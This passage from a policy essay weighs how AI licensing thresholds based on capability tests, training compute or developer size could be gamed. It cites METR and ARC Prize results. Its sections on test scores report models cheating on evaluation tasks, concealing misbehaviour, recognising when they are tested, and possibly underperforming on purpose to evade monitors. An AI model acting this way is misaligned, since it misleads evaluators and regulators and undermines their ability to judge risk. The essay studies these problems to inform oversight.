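An AI regulator could not copy the bulge method, which needs many cases. Ito and Sallee had more than a thousand cars to count each year, and Garicano and colleagues had about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Only a few developers build frontier models, so a cluster of three or four scores just under a threshold could easily be chance. Comparing what a firm declares with a second record needs far fewer cases. A cloud provider's bills might supply that record for computing power, but a biology test would have one only if somebody else also ran it.

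### What the drug regulator could see

A regulator that controls sales can also know more about a product than anyone else outside the company. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the versions in medical journals. The FDA held unfavourable results that the journals left out or presented more favourably. Doctors who relied on the journals would have thought the drugs worked better than the full evidence suggested.

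The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, which gives companies a reason to hide bad results from it, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why hiding a trial is difficult. A drug under study in the United States must be registered with the FDA, which sees the trials and their results at about the same time as the company. Hospitals, clinics and funding agencies know about the trials too. Companies also have good reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they expect to need its approval for their next products, and new drugs are the most profitable.

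The antidepressant comparison shows that unfavourable results reached the FDA, which had the power to block a sale. It can't show that companies told the FDA everything, since a result withheld from both the agency and the journals would not appear in it. A result missing only from the journals wasn't necessarily hidden by the company, because an editor may have rejected the article.

Companies are less diligent once they have approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to study these drugs further, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. The FDA can still take a drug off the market, but by then patients may depend on it, so this threat is probably weaker than the threat of refusing approval. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether drug approval is worthwhile overall.

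### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

A drug is the same molecule after approval as before, so the regulator can learn about the product it approved from the experience of thousands of patients. But developers and customers can change what an AI model is able to do by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new material) or connecting it to other software. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear way to decide when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

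Car and drug regulators also have agreed-upon measures. NOx emissions are measured in grams per mile, and doctors have decades of data on how drugs damage the liver. Nobody has a comparable scale for how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and testers may not think of the worst dangers. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

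AI developers also don't have the same reasons as drug companies to test well. A drug company has to show that its drug works, so a weak trial usually counts against it, but a weak test helps an AI developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold. The developer's position is closer to that of a car manufacturer, which also wants a low reading on an emissions test, or a drug company testing for side effects, which a small trial can miss.

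Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that recognized a test, but an AI developer might send a regulator a misleading result without meaning to. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could lead an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

Control over sales also matters less for AI. An unapproved drug on a shelf poses little danger and earns nothing, but a developer can use an unreleased model in its own work, and a thief could copy it. For this reason Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should sometimes come before training, or before a company runs a large data centre. Permission would then depend less on a finished model's test scores, but the regulator would have to know about the project much earlier.

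Carpenter and Ezell think approval is still possible for AI despite these problems. They point out that the companies supplying the computing power may be able to see large training runs, and that there may never be many frontier developers to watch. But AI has nothing like the oversight of American banks, for which government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Drug regulation also took a long time to develop. A 1906 American law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the government began reviewing drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and it did not require companies to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Europe long had looser rules, but it moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider its rules the stricter of the two. This shows that countries do not always compete by weakening their standards, which is encouraging for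 international AI rules. But the change took decades, and AI developers replace their leading models within months.

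## How much does a capability test depend on who runs it?

AI testers have no agreed unit like grams per mile, so a model's score depends on choices the testers make. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), developers now list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the dangerous activities, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. A regulator applying a capability threshold would need to follow the same steps, and would also have to decide where to set the threshold and what to do about a model that scores close to it.

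### Choosing the tasks

Most evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score, because they need many attempts. Such tasks tend to overstate what models can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has found that they generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. Earlier models solved many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI, in which models manage much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest.

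A developer that wants a low score can therefore reasonably argue for messy, realistic tasks, and a regulator that wants early warning can reasonably argue for tidy ones.

A developer can also avoid the hardest test altogether. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the policy of the Emirati company G42, under which testing starts with public benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower than another organisation's model that is definitely below the capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This spares an honest company an expensive test, but it would also spare a company that made little effort on the public benchmarks.

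### Getting the best out of the model

Testers probably have the most discretion in how they elicit a model's capabilities. A model needs software, called a harness or scaffold, to pass it the task, carry out its actions and control its memory.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, built to test how well an AI system learns something new. People can solve all of them. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need, so a model that wins with extra actions gets less credit. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations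 instead of cutting them off.

If a law required a licence at 80 percent, Astra would be under the line with the Standard harness and far over it with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a big testing budget doesn't prove that the elicitation was good. The score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected, but never fell below 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter.

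ARC Prize had a legitimate reason for each set-up. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, which makes comparisons fair, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A safety regulator should care more about the Provider Adapter results, because customers and criminals will both use whatever works best.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff, puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked through its attempts and found that the harness was discarding its reasoning after every action. They changed two settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair.

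OpenAI investigated because it wanted a higher score, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9 percent. If a high score had meant needing a licence, the company would have had little reason to question the 62.7 percent. It could have sent that figure to the regulator, since it was true and a respected outside body had obtained it by its usual method. People check results they dislike more carefully than results they like, and a licensing requirement would give developers a reason to dislike high scores.

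However, no one proposes to license models based on their skill at puzzle games. This gap is also probably larger than most, because memory matters a great deal in a long game and hardly at all in a test of single questions.

### Deciding what counts as a success

METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which its researchers proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

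Models sometimes cheat on these tasks by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the instructions forbid. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR normally marks cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when METR excluded the cheating attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

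With a hypothetical licensing threshold of 24 hours, Sol falls below it if cheating counts as failure and above it under either of the other methods. An honest evaluator could defend counting cheating as failure, because the model didn't do the task. But finding the hidden answer takes some skill, and an attacker wouldn't care whether the model followed the rules. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most here, so it isn't a neutral choice. A developer that wanted to avoid the licence could ask for METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure.

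The margins of error are also wide. METR's 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 40 hours when it counted cheating as failure and 13 to 11,400 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts, so a 24-hour threshold falls inside both. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

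METR's results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, show the combined effect of several choices. METR gave the model's time horizon as 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, but also published the results that other choices would produce. The right-hand column assumes a hypothetical threshold of three hours.

| Choice | 50 percent time horizon | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own Codex harness | Under 1 hour | Below |
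| METR's harness, with cheating marked as failure | 2 h 42 min | Below |
| The same, without seven flawed tasks | 3 h 28 min | Above |
| METR's harness, with cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min | Above |
| Cheating counted as success, without the flawed tasks | 5 h 15 min | Above |

The Codex figure comes from a slightly different set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. Those 14 runs were enough to move the estimate by about an hour.

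METR found the seven flawed tasks by reviewing the model's failed runs. It warned that this procedure is biased, because removing unfair failures can only raise the score. A developer that wanted a low score could instead search the model's successes for tasks that were too easy and remove those. The resulting score would be misleading even if each deletion were justified.

None of these figures changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds it assessed. METR expected the time horizons of OpenAI's models to stay under 20 hours for the next six months, and it considered even 20 hours too short for a model to cause a catastrophe. The choice of tester therefore matters much less when a model is far below the level considered dangerous.

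### Setting the line and judging a near miss

A legal threshold based on the length of tasks a model can do must also specify a success rate. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for a 50 percent success rate but at only about 30 minutes for an 80 percent rate. A law covering models that "can do" two-hour tasks would therefore include this one at the 50 percent rate but not at the 80 percent rate. Thresholds defined in words leave even more room for interpretation. OpenAI's policy has a biology threshold for models that give novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021, and a biologist and a company lawyer could easily disagree about what is meaningful.

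Developers currently set their own capability thresholds and can change them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. Under a licensing law, a developer would lose that power, but it could still dispute whether its model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic had a near miss of this kind in the same report. It said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's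 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

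More data did not settle the matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, while METR got 1.9 in November, partly because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

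Suppose the legal line were a factor of two. Anthropic, with a best estimate of 1.9, would not need a licence if the rule applied only to developers whose best estimate was above the line. It would need one if developers had to show with 95 percent confidence that they were below the line, because the interval reaches 2.8. Requiring confidence gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since a vague result could mean they need a licence. But it also requires licences from some developers that really are below the line.

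### What a finding of "below the line" assumes

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list three assumptions behind a finding that an existing model can't do something dangerous. The evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. A model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the proxy task used to test for it, since otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm another way. And the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability.

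They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Testers can work with experts who know how such people operate, and can use versions of the model that have no safety training and aren't available to the public. When the danger is a model causing harm on its own initiative, they see no way yet to justify assuming that testers have drawn out its full capabilities. The model might find ways to cause harm that no human would, or deliberately underperform on the tests.

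A finding about future models requires more assumptions than one about current models. Testers look for precursor abilities, which are weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for someone to run a test before the dangerous ones do. Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists to predict how large the gap between the two will be, or even whether there will be one.

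One proposal is for the law to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. The duty to disclose seems sensible and not very burdensome. But the proposal's supporters acknowledge that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict regulator could use the halt requirement to stop a good deal of frontier work, which would make hiding capabilities much more tempting.

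Even an outside evaluator may depend on the developer's word. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. If a developer lied about such things, a competent and honest evaluator could report a score that was too low. But a false assurance is easier to punish than a weak test, because somebody has to put it in writing and colleagues may know that it is false.

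### Models that recognize a test

AI models can often detect when they are being tested, even if nobody trained them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the previous model. But it revealed that it had detected a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent for the previous model.

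Those figures don't show that Opus 4.6 underperformed on the tests it recognized. But research has shown that models can be made to score below their ability, so a regulator can't assume that a low score is accurate just because the developer and the tester were both honest. A dishonest developer could also blame the model for a low score that its own staff had arranged.

Evaluators look for signs of underperformance in the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked 81 transcripts with a monitor, which flagged seven as suspicious. Staff read those seven and judged them all false alarms. The monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples in an earlier trial. METR thought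 deliberate underperformance unlikely but said it had no great way to rule it out.

A lack of warning signs is not necessarily reassuring either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to check for this with ordinary testing before release, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

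O'Brien's remedies include keeping models' reasoning readable to humans and monitoring models more closely after release. Monitoring is probably more robust, since it doesn't depend on the test having worked. But it comes too late for a rule that requires permission before release, and the public never sees models that developers use only internally.

### Bad faith or bad testing?

A model can score low on a capability test because the evaluator rushed, lacked skill, or wanted a low score, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

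Even good evaluators often work in a hurry. METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Nobody has suggested that either side acted in bad faith, but a developer that wanted a weak test could create a very similar schedule.

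The size of a discrepancy doesn't show whether a developer was dishonest, either. A factor of 20 stood out in the Volkswagen tests, but METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by more than that, and nobody at METR was dishonest. If a developer's score were a fifth of the regulator's, the regulator would have grounds to ask questions, but not to allege fraud.

Internal records are better evidence of intent. If a company's engineers had already recorded a higher score with another harness, submitting only the lower score would be concealment. A regulator could also compare the effort a company put into its safety tests with the effort it put into benchmarks for its launch, and ask for an explanation if the company spent months improving its coding score but only an afternoon on biology.

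The law can also avoid the question of intent by setting a minimum standard of effort. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a model deceives the testers. A regulator could then object to a poor test without proving that the developer made it poor on purpose. But the meaning of "state-of-the-art" is open to argument, and most of the people best placed to define it work for the developers.

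### What outside testers can and cannot measure

Much of the spread comes from relying on one tester, one set-up and one date. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses. A regulator could go further and apply the threshold to the highest score from any reasonable set-up. Astra's score would then be 99.9 percent, and OpenAI would gain nothing by submitting the 62.7 percent result. A developer that wanted a low score would have to make sure every outside tester missed the better set-up too. That isn't easy, because outside testers sometimes get more out of a model than the developer does with its own tools. For example, METR's harness got more out of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than OpenAI's Codex harness did.

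A rule could fairly use the highest score from any complete set-up, but not a score that combines the best results on each separate task. METR calculated such a combined score by imagining a model that did as well on each task as whichever real model had done best. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with the 2 hours 42 minutes METR had measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that this method rewards luck, and that no such model could be built if it had only one attempt at each task.

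Retesting helps because elicitation improves after release. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The EU code requires an updated report at least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable on the market. Under a licensing system, a model that tested below the threshold in March could therefore need a licence in September, even if the model itself hadn't changed. This is right for safety, but it makes planning harder for developers.

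Outsiders are getting deeper access. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. From August to October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote afterwards that reviewers get a clearer picture with more access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

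This access is voluntary and comes with conditions. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. A regulator with legal powers could insist on seeing everything, but full access might not settle the question. METR had seen the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, and much of it still had several plausible interpretations. After eleven weeks, METR's overall estimate of the AI R&D speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.

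Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection were meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR could say little about models that can handle longer tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

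Who runs a test matters especially when the task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful. A computer could not have marked that test, so the result depended on the researchers' opinion. If a threshold covers such abilities, a developer that disagrees with the result can always ask for a different judge.

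## Does counting computing power instead of test scores remove the problem?

Counting the arithmetic used to train a model avoids many of these disputes, because the figure stays the same even if the model underperforms on tests or its developer chooses a poor harness. Heim and Koessler (2024) list other practical advantages in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so the figure is a rough guide to risk. Larger runs also cost more, so a high threshold spares small developers.

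Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to identify models that deserve attention, then use capability evaluations to decide what precautions each one needs. A developer over the compute threshold would have to run the tests whatever it expected them to show, which would largely prevent strategic ignorance. But if permission to release the model depended on the results, the developer would still gain from a low score.

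### How the calculation works

The European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a large dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model processes during training. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

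Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 that American rules have used.

The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. The two methods use different company records, so an inspector with both sets could check one result against the other.

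Developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer whose true total was 1.25 × 10^25 could therefore report 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith and appear to be below the threshold. Even with that margin of error, compute estimates are far more precise than METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a 30 percent error equals a little over two months of growth.

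Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings systemic-risk duties (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can be before training begins. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the Act may also cover models they keep in-house.

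In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is in force, uses the same threshold. The developer in the example would therefore have systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under the California law.

### What counts as training

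The formula is simple, but deciding which computation to include is harder. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data or to try a technique that fails. The Commission answered both questions in its guidelines 11 days later. Developers must count the compute used to generate artificial data that isn't publicly accessible, including any samples they discard. They needn't count evaluations, or experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

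Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen when one AI model discovers a better way to train the next. The Commission's wording doesn't clearly settle this, because the discovery might reach the next model without passing through a human. The question will matter more as developers automate their research.

Whether a model exceeds a computing threshold can depend on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that post-training, which includes fine-tuning, took 10 to 20 percent of the total. If a model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and post-training made up a fifth of the total, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25. The model would be below the EU's threshold on Heim and Koessler's definition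 and above it on the Commission's. Countries that agreed on a number but not a definition could classify the same model differently, and a developer could lawfully choose the country with the less strict definition.

### More capability for the same compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, developers could match a model that needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP with about 7 × 10^24 two years later, which is under the EU's threshold. If doubling took 13 months, they would need about 1.4 × 10^25, which is still over the threshold.

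Developers can also use more computation when the model is running. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that extra computation during use might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the EU, US and UK instruments Ansari compared has a threshold for computation during use.

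These trends make the threshold a worse guide to danger, even if every developer reports honestly. CERRE (2025), a think tank, warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that this is ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. A developer can't easily cut its compute without falling behind rivals, who benefit from better methods too. If it stayed at 10^25 while they quadrupled their compute every year, it would have a sixteenth of theirs after two years.

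The Commission can change the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether it should raise or lower it. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, since the same capability now takes less compute. But cheaper computing also puts smaller companies over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Companies that dislike a threshold can therefore ask their governments to change it, without deceiving anyone.

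### Staying below the line and lying about it

A developer that plans a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps to the plan has lawfully avoided the EU's threshold, but one that uses 2 × 10^25 and never notifies the Commission is guilty of concealment, because the excess is too large to be an honest error.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on August 29, 2026, and some reportedly went to developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can fine companies for misleading answers and evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient. An evaluation might show that a model is surprisingly capable for its declared size, but it can't show how much compute the developer used.

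A developer whose model is above the computing threshold can also argue that it shouldn't be classified as a systemic risk, for example because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. This is lawful, and it makes sense for a large model with a narrow range of abilities. But a developer making that argument wants low test scores, so the problems with elicitation return. The Commission is still in a stronger position than a regulator using a capability threshold alone, because the developer has to substantiate its arguments and remains subject to the rules if they fail.

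The present system is weakest at checking the compute figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed how the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom approach compute and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Ansari reviewed rules and did not audit companies, so the study shows that false figures could go unnoticed, but not that anyone has submitted them.

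Reporting a false compute figure is probably riskier for a developer than reporting a false headcount is for a French employer, because the figure has to match chip logs and electricity bills, and many engineers know roughly how long a run took. It is also easier to disprove than a claim that a biology test was thorough. But this helps only if a regulator asks for the records. Ansari thinks cloud companies' billing data can already be used for monitoring, although each company sees only its own customers and none sees a developer's private data centre.

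### Has anyone trained a smaller model to avoid a rule?

No public evidence shows that a developer has arranged a training run to stay below a legal compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to do so but give no example. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, which suggests that many developers weren't trying very hard to stay under it. Still, avoidance could be hard to see from outside. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o1 had crossed 10^26.

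Even a clear drop in reported compute would be weak evidence that companies were avoiding regulation, because smaller models are also cheaper to run. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters costs about a quarter as much to run as one with 400 billion. A company with millions of users might choose the smaller one for that reason alone. If it trained the model on the same 15 trillion tokens, training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. An outsider couldn't tell whether the company had chosen that size to save money or to avoid regulation. A shortage of chips or a more efficient training method could also reduce reported compute.

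Better evidence would be an internal document showing that a developer chose the size of a training run because of the threshold, or a developer that repeatedly resized its runs when the law changed. The evidence from Japan's car weights was similarly convincing because the bulges moved when the rules changed, but AI has had few thresholds and even fewer changes to them.

### Regulating the developer instead

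Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample text applies to any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a developer can't escape the law by understating its compute figures or test scores. They argue that a capability threshold would encourage strategic ignorance.

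They also point out that companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would need to update an entity-based trigger less often. American law already applies entity-based rules to many banks. A rule aimed at the company can also cover risks that no measurement of a model would reveal, such as poor security around a secret training method.

Some existing and draft rules count money as well as compute. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June and has since turned into a draft federal bill.

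| Rule or proposal | Status | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | In force | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million in compute |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
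| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Proposal | Developers spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Anthropic's framework | Published in June 2026 | Developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |

A large company could hardly evade these financial tests. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion would have to conceal almost 99 percent of it to get below $500 million, while reporting a different figure to its investors and the tax authorities. Research spending is easier to disguise, because accountants have some freedom to label an engineer's salary as product support. But a company spending $10 billion on research would have to relabel 90 percent of it to get down to the $1 billion threshold.

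A developer could try splitting itself into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. California's law adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

The combined triggers leave a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan's text doesn't. A rich company could avoid both California's law and Anthropic's framework by keeping every model below the compute threshold. That would probably mean not building frontier models, at least while they need very large training runs.

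An entity-based trigger also leaves developers some reasons to hide capabilities. It determines which developers the law covers, but not what the law requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on those requirements, and the options they mention range from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. If a covered developer needs permission for each new model, a worrying test result can still delay a release, so the developer gains by concealing it.

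Thresholds based on revenue or spending could miss a small developer that trains a large model. At the speed in the Commission's example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million hours of H100 time. Assuming the chips rent for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $112 million. A start-up with wealthy investors and no sales could pay that and remain far below both $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A compute threshold would catch the start-up if it reported the run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable at present, though it also advises against using compute alone.

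Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules and that society should invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure.

A state-run project might have no revenue, and its government could classify the budget. That government would also enforce the rule, so other countries would need their own way to find the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in frontier regulation. That would give governments that buy their chips abroad a reason to join, but it would have much less influence over those that can make their own.

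## What have AI developers disclosed and withheld so far?

No government licenses frontier models in general yet, so the record consists mostly of what developers have chosen to disclose. In 2026 they announced dangerous capabilities quickly but were slow to report break-ins by their own models. The public learned something about the models Anthropic uses only in-house, mainly because the company published some details and then let outsiders look further.

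### Capabilities that companies announced

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, became known by accident. In March 2026, a draft blog post about it was in a data store that anyone could search. Fortune told Anthropic, which closed the store to the public and blamed "human error" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was already drafting an announcement, so the accident doesn't show that it meant to keep the model secret.

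Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In tests, the model had found critical flaws in internet infrastructure that programmers had missed for years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave cybersecurity firms access under a scheme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair the most important software first. Skeptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, believed the company, partly because it had identified many real bugs and partly because large technology firms were cooperating and a false claim would soon have backfired.

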